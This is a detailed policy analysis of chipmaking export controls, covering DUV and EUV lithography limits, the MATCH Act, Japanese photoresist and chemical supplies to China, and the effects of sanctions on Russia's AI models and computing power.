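The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure is roughly

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the foundry's skill and cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres and put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.265, these immersion machines can print features of 38 nanometres, the limit that The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* also gives. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a smaller NA of 0.33 and an easier k₁ of 0.32, an EUV scanner prints features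 of 13 nanometres.

The finest wiring in a typical 7-nanometre chip has lines about 20 nanometres wide with gaps of the same width, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres. (The "7" is a marketing name, not a measurement of the chip.) A single immersion exposure cannot print a pattern that repeats more often than every 76 nanometres. The foundry therefore prints and etches every second line, 80 nanometres apart. It then recoats the wafer, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, and prints and etches the remaining lines. EUV could print the whole pattern in one exposure.

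Foundries can also deposit a film on both sides of each printed line, then remove the original line, which leaves two thinner ones. Doing this twice gives four lines for each one printed, but cutting them to length usually requires further exposures. Every method adds deposition and etching steps, and each new pattern must line up with the last to within a few nanometres.

Repeated DUV exposures work well for skilled chipmakers. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV. China's leading foundry, SMIC, now uses repeated DUV exposures to make Huawei's Ascend AI processors, but much less efficiently. According to the Hindustan Times, industry insiders think about 40 per cent of the chips on an SMIC wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

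If a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, a foundry gets 48 good chips at 80 per cent yield and 24 at 40 per cent, so each good chip takes twice as much machine time at the lower yield. Extra exposures also add machine time. ASML rates one of its common immersion scanners at 275 wafers an hour and one of its EUV scanners at 160. A layer that needs three immersion exposures therefore takes 39 seconds per wafer, compared with 22.5 seconds for a single EUV exposure. That is 1.75 times as long per wafer, or 3.5 times as long per good chip if the yield is also halved.

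The multiple applies only to the finest layers, because foundries with EUV still print the simpler ones with DUV. The difference in cost is also smaller than the difference in time, because immersion DUV machines cost $60 million to $80 million each, while *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, prices EUV machines at $150 million to $400 million. But a failed chip wastes etching, deposition and materials as well as scanner time.

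Designers can recover some of the loss by making chips smaller. In the simplest model of yield, the usable share is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A fall from 80 to 40 per cent means about four times as many defects. If the designer splits the chip in two, 63 per cent of the halves will work, and the manufacturer can discard bad halves before joining good ones together. Huawei has built AI processors from two joined pieces. Yields can also improve as SMIC gains experience, and the state can subsidise expensive chips in the meantime. The number of scanners is a firmer limit than cost if China cannot buy or build more of them.

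### The present controls

| Government | Main controls | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | It has allowed no EUV exports to China since 2019. It has required licences for newer immersion scanners since 2023, and for two older models since September 2024 | Sales of older immersion scanners to many Chinese factories |
| United States | Since October 2022 it has restricted equipment for advanced chips and the help that Americans can give Chinese factories | Equipment for many older processes |
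| Japan | It has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023 | Licensed sales and older equipment |

In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. ASML's sales to China are therefore still subject mainly to Dutch controls.

The biggest gap in the controls concerns the NXT:1980i, the older of the ASML immersion scanners that matter most here. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* explains that the controls keep advanced DUV equipment from particular Chinese companies but otherwise allow its sale in China. The same scanner can print car chips or AI chips, and once it is in a Chinese factory, a foreign government cannot easily check which it is printing.

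Components are another gap in the controls. When the three governments first agreed on restrictions, SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* argued that they had neglected the parts and chemicals a Chinese scanner maker would need. The controls also do little about machines already in China. Chinese companies are upgrading old scanners to make them faster and more accurate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

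### How many machines and chips China has

Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, an American think tank, estimates that China imported about 90 immersion scanners a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. According to the Hindustan Times, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The two figures are consistent, since 180 new machines would have raised the total from about 160 to 340.

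ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Its sales to China would fall only from about €9.6 billion to €9 billion, because its total sales are growing from about €33 billion to an expected €44 billion or €45 billion.

Estimates of AI chip stocks are much rougher. In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk estimated that China had the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s and America the equivalent of more than 30 million. He thought Chinese companies could use the equivalent of almost another million through data centres in South-east Asia. His figure for China's stock covers Chinese-designed chips, so the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought or smuggled would add to it. Even so, the American lead is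 probably at least tenfold.

### The case for stopping DUV sales

Brown's paper *DUV Immersion Lithography: The Foundation of US AI Compute Advantage* argues that the United States and its allies should cut off the remaining sales. He told ChinaTalk that the United States can end remote access to chips at any time and can refuse to export more of them, but has very little leverage over chips that China makes with its own supply chain. He considers lithography the hardest part of that chain to replace, and expects that China will not build large numbers of immersion scanners good enough for AI chips until sometime in the 2030s.

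Brown then estimates the most that China could produce. He assumes that it learns to make its own etching and deposition machines, moves all its current scanners to its most advanced factories, and uses them only for AI chips. Under these generous assumptions, China would produce only about a tenth as much as the United States through 2035. He thinks China could approach parity in about ten years if it kept importing scanners at the rate of 2024 and 2025 and gave AI chips priority over others, and if American production leveled off.

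The parity scenario depends heavily on those other conditions. By a rough calculation, another 90 scanners a year would give China about 1,150 by the start of 2035, 3.4 times as many as it had at the start of 2026. If output rose in proportion, China would go from a tenth of American production to about a third. Reaching parity would also require slower American growth or much better use of each machine. A third would still be a large change from a tenth, and Brown says the size of the lead matters more than whether China overtakes.

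The benefit might also take years to arrive. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that Brown's organisation split from, estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If China's scanners could support much more than that, something else must be limiting output now, such as poor yields, a shortage of memory or the use of scanners for other products. Stopping new scanners would then do little until China had fixed those problems.

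Brown does not convert his estimate into months of lag between AI models. He expects a ban to preserve the American advantage in computing power into the 2030s, giving the United States more time to deal with the consequences of AGI. The effect on models would be smaller than the effect on chips. China could reduce the effect on models further by renting or importing chips, so a ban on scanners is worth much less if the US government allows this.

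### Whether China can build its own scanners

The ban would slow China only until it could replace the scanners. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists official Chinese targets of making immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China appears to have missed the first target, since SMIC was still testing a Chinese immersion scanner in 2025. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* puts China's output of DUV machines at about five a year. The article does not explain this number, but even several times as many would fall well short of 90.

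In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Former ASML engineers on the team had reverse-engineered ASML's machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TrendForce also described the prototype as reverse-engineered from older ASML tools.

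Nobody outside the project appears to have verified the report. It is more modest than an earlier claim in Chinese media that Huawei would start trial production with EUV in 2025 and mass production in 2026. No primary source confirmed that claim, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined*. A serious project could plausibly have reached the stage of having a machine that makes light but no chips.

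The former ASML engineers matter because they know which designs failed as well as which one worked. If Reuters is right, people who had worked on EUV machines reached China despite an export ban that kept out every machine. But ASML buys the mirrors for its scanners, which need extraordinarily smooth surfaces, from the German company Zeiss, so an engineer who installed and aligned them at ASML would not necessarily know how to make them.

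A production machine also has to print more than a hundred wafers an hour, day after day, and place each pattern accurately. ASML shipped its first EUV test machines to research centres in 2006. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first commercial electronics made with EUV to 2019. If China needed only half those 13 years, a prototype from early 2025 would lead to commercial chips in about 2031. China knows that EUV works, which ASML did not, but it has to build domestically a supply chain that ASML could assemble from several countries. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* also starts from ASML's history and adjusts for such differences.

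### What critics expect to go wrong

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* traces China's lithography effort to a national science and technology plan that predates the controls. But a ban would change the incentives of Chinese foundries. SMIC has little reason to put up with a worse Chinese scanner while it can buy from ASML. If it couldn't, Chinese toolmakers would gain a guaranteed customer and, more importantly, a factory in which to find and fix their machines' faults.

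Critics also worry that Chinese companies would study ASML's machines if ASML could no longer service them. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told the Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build scanners. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. The danger is real, but China can already take machines apart, and apparently has. A ban on servicing would make more machines available for study, though one or two might be enough to learn how the parts fit together. It would also free the engineers who maintain the machines to work for Aishengna, which could help the company more than the extra machines would.

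Losing sales to China could weaken ASML's research. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion a year is at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually quoted for servicing alone. But ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. *Washington will Chinas Chipfabriken den Stecker ziehen*, from the German investor site aktiencheck.de, suggests that ASML could sell some of the freed production slots to other customers. Those sales would not fully replace the lost ones, because much of the demand is for EUV machines and China buys DUV. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get a larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, so they may have more to lose.

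A ban on DUV machines would also affect products unrelated to AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand production without more of these machines. The ban would therefore also hurt Western buyers of those chips.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which its bipartisan sponsors announced on 2 April 2026, would turn much of Brown's proposal into law. The first of its two main parts would stop sales anywhere in China of machines the country cannot make for itself, including immersion DUV scanners. The second applies to "covered facilities", the factories of Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, it would cut them off from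 foreign equipment, servicing and technical support.

The United States would first ask its allies to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version gives them 150 days, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. After that, the Commerce Department must impose the controls on equipment from any ally that has not complied, provided that diplomacy has been exhausted and further delay would harm national security. The version that a House committee approved in April by 36 votes to eight allows 240 days, as amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* points out. If the president signed the Senate version in late December 2026, allies would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with the full extension.

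By 4 December the bill was close to passing. The previous day Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had become the last of the congressional leaders to agree to put it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet published the defence bill's final text or voted on it, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

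In an important concession, the negotiators agreed to let toolmakers service restricted machines in China if they get an American licence, whereas the earlier text would have refused permission. This weakens the part of the bill that could have worked fastest, because a servicing ban, unlike a sales ban, would affect the 340 or so scanners already there. Repeated exposures increase wear on the machines, and small errors build up unless engineers correct them and replace worn parts. Chinese technicians can do some of this work, so a full ban would probably have reduced output and accuracy gradually, at an uncertain rate. If the Commerce Department refuses most licences, the concession will make little difference.

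On 4 December, the Dutch government rejected the US compromise on the MATCH Act, according to tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, an Italian summary of a Bloomberg report. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, had already told parliament that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it", as Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) reported. If the bill passes, his government will look for ways to prevent its enforcement. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

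The United States could probably make ASML comply with a US order without Dutch consent, because ASML's scanners contain American parts and a subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. But ASML might then face penalties in China, which this year adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions. American officials would also find it harder to track scanners and spare parts if Dutch customs officers and regulators stopped helping them.

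The newsletter amuse on X, which opposes the bill, argues that a fixed deadline would also prevent useful bargains. In a hypothetical example, Jetten offers to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at a few advanced factories if ASML can keep supplying older scanners. Trump might be unable to accept because the bill requires allied controls to have the same effect as American ones. Stopping service at the factories that make AI chips could slow China sooner than a wider ban on sales.

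Supporters can reply that years of negotiation without a deadline left a large gap in the controls. The Netherlands stopped EUV sales to China under American pressure in 2019 and later restricted some DUV machines, but five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. China used the delay to stock up, and the bill's grace period could let it do so again. At the recent rate of 90 a year, Chinese foundries would receive 37 more immersion scanners in 150 days, or 59 in 240, and they would have an incentive to order more.

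## Chipmaking chemicals and materials

The 340 or so DUV scanners in Chinese factories can run for years, but every wafer that passes through them uses up chemicals. China imports most of the advanced ones, largely from Japan. A government that withheld them could affect machines that no export ban can take back. Five materials matter most:

- Silicon wafers are thin slices of a very pure crystal. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's supply.
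- Photoresist, or resist, records the pattern that the scanner projects.
- Hydrogen fluoride dissolves silicon oxide, so factories use it to clean and etch wafers.
- Deposition gases leave thin films behind. Dichlorosilane, for example, reacts on a hot wafer and deposits silicon, or silicon nitride if ammonia is present.
- Polishing slurries contain fine abrasive particles that grind each layer flat. On an uneven surface, parts of the next pattern would print out of focus.

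Tiny impurities in chipmaking chemicals can ruin wafers. In January 2019, TSMC used a batch of photoresist containing an ingredient that the supplier had mishandled. TSMC had to scrap so many wafers that it cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million.

### Why suppliers are hard to replace

Before a factory buys a chemical from a new supplier, it qualifies the product. Engineers run test wafers, adjust the exposure and etching to suit the new chemical, and check the finished chips for defects. Because they have tuned their machines to the old formula, an equally good photoresist can still lower the yield at first.

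They may also have to repeat the work many times. 虎嗅网's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that processors and memory chips need different resists, and that different layers of the same chip may too. Suppliers usually develop advanced resists together with the factory that will use them. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading Japanese supplier, told the Taipei Times that developing a new resist takes up to two years.

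### How long a stock would last

A Chinese factory can stockpile scanners before a ban, but photoresist is harder to stockpile because it deteriorates in storage. Published estimates of its shelf life differ, and none cites a manufacturer. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) repeats a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of three to six months for advanced resists, while a pseudonymous columnist quoted by Asia Times gives six to 12 months for resists in general.

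The time a factory can keep going at its normal rate is

months of production = the smaller of S and L

where S is its stock, in months of normal use, and L is the remaining shelf life. Suppose supplies stop when a factory has six months of fresh resist. With a shelf life of three months, it can use only half of the stock before the rest expires. With a shelf life of 12 months, it can run normally for six months, or at half speed for a year. Rationing can't carry it past the expiry date, although a desperate factory could test old resist and accept more defects.

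If a replacement took two years, the factory would have nothing to use for at least 12 months in the best case and 21 months in the worst. Chinese developers could still train models, because the chips in their data centres would keep working and they could still get some new chips from abroad. If the shortage slowed their progress by 10 per cent, which is only an assumption, it would add about one to two months to China's lag.

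The gap would be shorter if Chinese companies already had a usable resist and needed only to qualify it and make more. A columnist in Asia Times claims that SMIC's efficiency fell by 20 per cent when Shin-Etsu interrupted deliveries in 2021. Even if that is true, the damage was brief, since SMIC's revenue rose by 39 per cent that year.

### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals sold to South Korea: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimides, the last used mainly in flexible screens. Japan supplied at least about 70 per cent of the world's needs for each. The two governments were disputing compensation for Koreans forced to work for Japanese companies during the Second World War, though Japan justified the controls on security grounds.

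The measure was much milder than an embargo. Exporters could no longer use a general licence and had to apply for each contract, which could take about 90 days. It covered EUV resists but not the older grades that Samsung and SK Hynix used for most of their chips.

Hydrogen fluoride exports fell the most. Japanese customs recorded no shipments to South Korea in August 2019, and South Korea's annual imports from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020. The economists Ryo Makioka and Hongyong Zhang later found a sharp fall in the trade data too.

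Korean companies quickly replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Soulbrain was already building a plant when the controls began, and the Korean government sped up its paperwork. In January 2020 the government said that Soulbrain could mass-produce hydrogen fluoride with no more than about one part per trillion of impurities. Japan's sales of the chemical to South Korea did not return to their old level.

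Photoresist was harder to replace. In 2019 only three companies, all Japanese, supplied EUV resist for advanced production. Samsung reportedly got some from a Belgian joint venture that the Japanese company JSR controlled, which put the supply outside Japan's export law. The first Korean-made EUV resist, from Dongjin Semichem, passed Samsung's tests in December 2021, almost two and a half years after the controls began. Even then, Japan supplied nearly 80 per cent of South Korea's photoresist imports, down from about 93 per cent in 2018. Imports of fluorinated polyimides changed little.

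Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix reported stopping production for lack of the chemicals. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but they had been falling since December 2018, when memory prices were dropping. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

China could probably replace hydrogen fluoride even faster than South Korea did. It mines most of the world's fluorspar, the mineral used to make the chemical, and Japanese suppliers bought crude acid from China to purify. Photoresist would take longer to replace, and a joint ban by Japan, the United States and Europe would cut off the Belgian supply that helped Samsung.

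### What the control lists cover

Hydrogen fluoride was on export control lists long before AI chips became a concern. The Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons, lists it because it is used to make nerve agents such as sarin. Licensing officials check whether a buyer might use it to make weapons, and ordinary industrial grades are pure enough for that. To slow chipmaking, they would focus on the ultra-pure grades and the factories that receive them.

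For chip materials, the United States, Japan and the European Union largely follow a common list agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. The list covers resists for light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. That includes EUV resists, which work at 13.5 nanometres, but China can hardly use these because it has no production EUV machines. The list doesn't cover argon fluoride (ArF) resists, which SMIC needs for its most advanced chips, because they work at exactly 193 nanometres.

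The list also includes very pure phosphine and arsine, gases that alter silicon's electrical properties, but not ordinary silicon wafers or dichlorosilane. The United States goes further by regulating the end use. Since October 2022, American suppliers have needed a licence to send any item, including a chemical, to a Chinese factory if they know it will help make advanced chips. That rule does not generally cover photoresist made in Japan.

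Sources disagree on whether Japan has gone further. According to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*, Japan has begun to require case-by-case licences for ArF and EUV resists and has put about 110 Chinese chip companies under closer scrutiny. 虎嗅网 says Japan has never restricted resist exports to China. The number 110 may come from a different measure, Japan's general blacklist, which grew to about 110 Chinese organisations in early 2025 according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan tightens chipmaking export controls amid US-China tech tensions*. That article's account of the year's new controls mentions no chip chemicals. The claim about ArF licences is doubtful without confirmation from Japan.

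### How much China makes for itself

TrendForce's report credits Japan with over 70 per cent of the world photoresist market and 95 per cent of EUV resist. 虎嗅网 puts four Japanese companies' share of advanced resists at 90 per cent. For China's own production, 金融界's *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段* (2026), a summary of a Chinese broker's research, gives figures from the China electronic materials industry association. They are much lower than 虎嗅网's:

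| Grade of resist and wavelength | Where chipmakers use it | Share of China's needs made in China (industry association) | The same (虎嗅网) |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line, 436 and 365 nm | About 20 layers of a 90 to 130 nm chip | 20–25% | Over 30% |
| Krypton fluoride (KrF), 248 nm | 25 to 30 layers of a 16 to 65 nm chip; over half the layers in recent DRAM | About 3% | Over 15% in 2025 |
| ArF, 193 nm | Over 35 immersion layers of a 7 nm chip | Under 1% | No figure |
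| EUV, 13.5 nm | The finest layers of the newest chips | No figure | Still in development |

For ArF, sales figures support the association. Nata Opto-electronic, one of China's leading suppliers, had sold six ArF products by 2025, and 虎嗅网 describes it as the only Chinese company supplying an immersion resist for 28-nanometre chips in commercial quantities. Yet its resist business took in little more than 20 million yuan in a year, about 0.3 per cent of a Chinese resist market that Báo Mới puts at 7 billion yuan in 2025.

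China reportedly aims to make 40 per cent of the photoresist it uses in 2026. It could get closer to that target by making more of the older grades, without much improving its ability to make AI chips.

### Reports that Japan had stopped supplies

In November 2025 China and Japan fell out over remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had stopped sending photoresist to China. Canon and Nikon do not make photoresist, and Mitsubishi Chemical supplies only an ingredient of it. Asia Times suspected that stock speculators were behind the posts, and shares in one Chinese company, Guofeng New Materials, rose by 46.5 per cent in four trading days.

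By early December some media were treating the story as almost certain. The Asia Business Daily's *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments* said industry insiders considered it settled, but acknowledged that no government or company had announced anything. On 3 December Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied that exports had stopped. TrendForce's report gives an innocent explanation from industry sources: Shin-Etsu was short of KrF capacity and had limited deliveries to smaller Chinese factories.

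A more detailed version from mid-2026 claimed that China's imports of semiconductor-grade resist from Japan had fallen by 95 per cent in the first quarter, to 111 tonnes. A fall of that size would have cut imports by about 700 tonnes a month. Chinese customs figures show total resist imports from Japan of between 1,495 and 1,958 tonnes a month from January to May, and 虎嗅网 found no sudden drop. These totals include resist for other products, such as display screens, so a smaller cut in ArF resist is possible, but the 95 per cent claim is hard to believe.

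### China's duties on dichlorosilane

China has meanwhile made one Japanese chemical more expensive for its own factories. Since 8 September 2026, importers of Japanese dichlorosilane have had to pay deposits of 80.8 per cent on one producer's gas and 99.2 per cent on other producers'. China accuses the producers of dumping, or selling below a fair price. The Next Web's *China put a 99.2% duty on a chemical chip fabs need* (2026) notes that importers will get the money back if the final ruling rejects that accusation. The ruling is due by 7 January 2027, with a possible six-month extension.

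The preliminary ruling by 商务部 (2026), China's commerce ministry, contains unusually detailed data on a chip chemical:

| | 2022 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's demand | 333 tonnes | 446 tonnes | 245 tonnes |
| Chinese output | 19 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 74 tonnes |
| Japan's share of the Chinese market | 79.6% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| Price of Japanese gas, per kilogram | 323 yuan | 223 yuan | 220 yuan |

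The ministry publishes figures for the main Chinese producer, Tangshan Sunfar, only as indexes and ranges. Together, these imply that its plant can make roughly 380 to 810 tonnes a year and ran at only 15 to 25 per cent of capacity in 2024. At full capacity, this one plant could apparently meet most or all of China's demand by volume.

Sunfar's gas was cheaper than the Japanese gas throughout the period, yet most buyers still paid more for the import, so volume may not have been the problem. Shin-Etsu and Air Liquide Japan told the ministry that their gas was reliable and of high quality, that customers used it for advanced chips and that it had passed those customers' qualification. The ministry rejected this because the companies had sent no evidence and admitted they did not know their customers' production results. It added that several customers bought both Chinese and Japanese gas,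 but did not say whether they used both for the same layers. Such use would show that Chinese gas is good enough for AI chips.

China's chipmakers may also be able to get dichlorosilane from South Korea. According to The Straits Times' *China hits Japan with anti-dumping measures on chip chemical* (2026), South Korea overtook Japan as China's largest supplier in 2025, and Japan provided only a third of imports in July 2026, worth $2.6 million. But these figures are for a customs category that the ministry says includes other products. At the prices and volumes in the ministry's ruling, a month's Japanese dichlorosilane would cost about $0.8 million, so the customs figures are a poor guide to this gas.

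Beijing is risking little money, since all the Japanese dichlorosilane that China bought in 2024 cost less than $10 million. The duties suggest that officials expect their factories to manage without cheap Japanese gas, and they give Sunfar customers who will help it find and fix its faults. They aren't evidence that China could manage without Japanese resist, because it has no idle resist plants.

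### Whether a ban could single out AI chips

Banning a whole grade of resist would affect many chips besides AI processors. KrF resist is used to make a great many ordinary chips, and a ban on ArF resist would also affect memory and the 28-nanometre chips in cars. Finer chips have more immersion layers, so an ArF ban would affect AI processors most, but they would be a small part of the production it stopped.

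Japan could be more precise by blocking sales of particular photoresist formulas to particular factories. Suppliers that develop a resist with a factory know roughly what it will be used for, while a company selling scanners may not know this about its machines. Tokyo would also have influence over JSR, one of the main suppliers, because a Japanese state-backed fund owns it. However, 聯合新聞網's *日本官方傳賣 JSR 股權 業界關注恐牽動半導體光阻液市場版圖* reports talk of a sale to Mitsui Chemicals.

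A ban on photoresist sales could target an advanced factory, but not specifically the AI chips it makes. SMIC makes both Huawei's phone processors and its AI processors on 7-nanometre lines, and both can use the same photoresist. If Japan halved the supply, SMIC could make fewer phone chips and just as many AI chips. A ban would have to cut off nearly all of the supply to reduce the number of AI chips.

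A nearly complete ban would be hard to enforce because the quantities are small. If each coating takes two millilitres, a factory that puts 10,000 wafers a month through 35 immersion layers needs 700 litres of resist a month. A Chinese factory making permitted chips could order a little extra and pass it on to another factory. The resist might not suit the second factory's process, and the supplier's engineers would not be there to help, so yields would probably fall. But SMIC already makes AI chips at low yields, and it might accept even lower ones to keep production going.

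## Russia

Since 2022 Western governments have withheld from Russia nearly everything they still debate withholding from China, even ordinary processors and patent licences. If broad denial can hold back a country's AI, the effect should be visible in Russia, but it is hard to separate from what would have happened anyway, because Russia makes no advanced chips, has lost many of its engineers and is fighting a war in which Ukrainian drones hit its data centres.

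### How far behind Russia is

German Gref, the head of Sber, said in September 2026 that Russian models trail Chinese ones by about half a year, and that Chinese models trail American ones by the same amount. That would put Russia about a year behind the frontier. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* reports that he blamed a shortage of computing power and expected the gap to last. Gref wants more chips and employs the engineers he praised, so he may have understated the lag and overstated how much of it chips explain.

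Sber's own tests roughly fit his estimate. Its model card for *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, a flagship model from 2026, gives an average of 60.1 on 15 tests, against 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. But Sber chose the tests, and compared its model with a version of DeepSeek's that does not reason at length before answering. GigaChat also did much worse on a test of using a computer's command line, scoring 13 per cent to DeepSeek's 29.

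Mamedov and colleagues' *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes how Sber pretrained its models from scratch for Russian. The Russian company T-Tech took a cheaper route. In *T-pro 2.0* (2026), its engineers explain that they started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, adapted the model to Russian, and trained it on answers from larger Qwen and DeepSeek models. They then compared it with others on mathematics problems in Russian:

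| Model | Developer | Translated 2024 contest | Russian olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | 6% | 13% |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Sber | 10% | 14% |
| T-pro 2.0 | T-Tech, from Alibaba's model | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 71% | 53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 80% | 62% |

The two models from T-Tech's competitors, Sber and Yandex, both date from 2025 and were not built to reason step by step. Neither was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored only 9 per cent on the translated contest. Still, T-pro scored almost the same as the Chinese model it was based on, so nearly all its mathematical ability came from Alibaba. No Russian developer has had to use false accounts on Claude to get this kind of help, because the Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

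Russian customers also use Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 per cent of the text on its cloud platform, Qwen 21 per cent and DeepSeek 13.5 per cent, according to Kommersant's *Восточный ветер в облаках* (2026). Most companies run these models on servers in Russia, so the Chinese developers could not cut them off. Access to hosted models is less secure. CNews' *Cloud.ru добавил внешние языковые модели в сервис Foundation Models* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, an American service that connects customers to many developers' models, left Russia in June 2026. Within weeks, the Russian provider Cloud.ru replaced it by reselling access to models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

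Sber argues that Russia should train its own models in case foreign developers stop sharing theirs. Russia's shortage of chips makes this precaution expensive. A draft law would require developers to train "sovereign" models inside the country, according to Sostav's *«Сбер» создает «суверенный» ИИ* (2026).

### Computing power and chips

Russia's data centres have a capacity of about 1.8 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 30.9 in China, according to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*. These figures cover all data centre uses, not only AI. Moscow and St Petersburg have about 80 per cent of Russia's capacity, and their power grids are near their limits. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that hold about 11 per cent of national capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026)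 says full repairs could take up to six months.

Some of the American chips that developers need for training still seem to reach Russia despite sanctions. The Russian company Kodik says that imports of AI servers through unofficial channels fell from thousands in 2024 to tens in 2026, while delivery times grew from two months to six (CNews, *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов*, 2026). *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia* (Bryanski, Reuters, November 2026) goes further, reporting that sanctions have halted imports of these chips and that Russia's supercomputers date from before the war.

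GigaChat 3.5 Ultra also gives a reason to doubt that Sber has only pre-war chips. Sber says it trained the model throughout in FP8, an eight-bit number format. Nvidia's A100, the chip in the main pre-war Russian AI supercomputers, has no built-in support for FP8. Its successor, the H100, supports FP8, but Nvidia began shipping it only in the autumn of 2022, months after the invasion. Sber therefore probably had access to newer hardware, though it could have rented it or used Chinese chips.

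After the drone strikes, President Putin signed a decree that lets Russian companies use foreign data centres if the security services agree. Kazakhstan has said it welcomes Sber and Yandex, and the Kazakh group Freedom Holding plans a cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. But under the American rule of November 2026, Russian companies could together use no more than about 42 of those eight-chip servers unless the chips' supplier had an American licence. Freedom's owner has also cut his business ties with Russia.

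Russian companies can design modern processors, but no factory in Russia can make them. The designers of the Elbrus and Baikal processors relied on TSMC, which stopped supplying them after the invasion of Ukraine. In January 2026 Sber bought 41.9 per cent of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, but Element mainly makes parts for defence and industry. Russia aims to produce 65-nanometre chips by 2030, which would be about 25 years behind the leading edge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

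China is the obvious replacement supplier, but it doesn't have enough AI chips for itself. Gref went there in May 2026 to ask for its best chips, and a source told Reuters the talks were inconclusive. SMIC's low yields limit Huawei's output, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are already competing for it. American controls on chipmaking in China therefore also limit what Russia can buy. VTB, another state bank, is testing a cluster of Chinese processors, but Vadim Kulik, a senior executive at the bank, said bringing such technology to Russia on an industrial scale was difficult (24tv's *Навіть чіпи замінили на китайські* (2026)).

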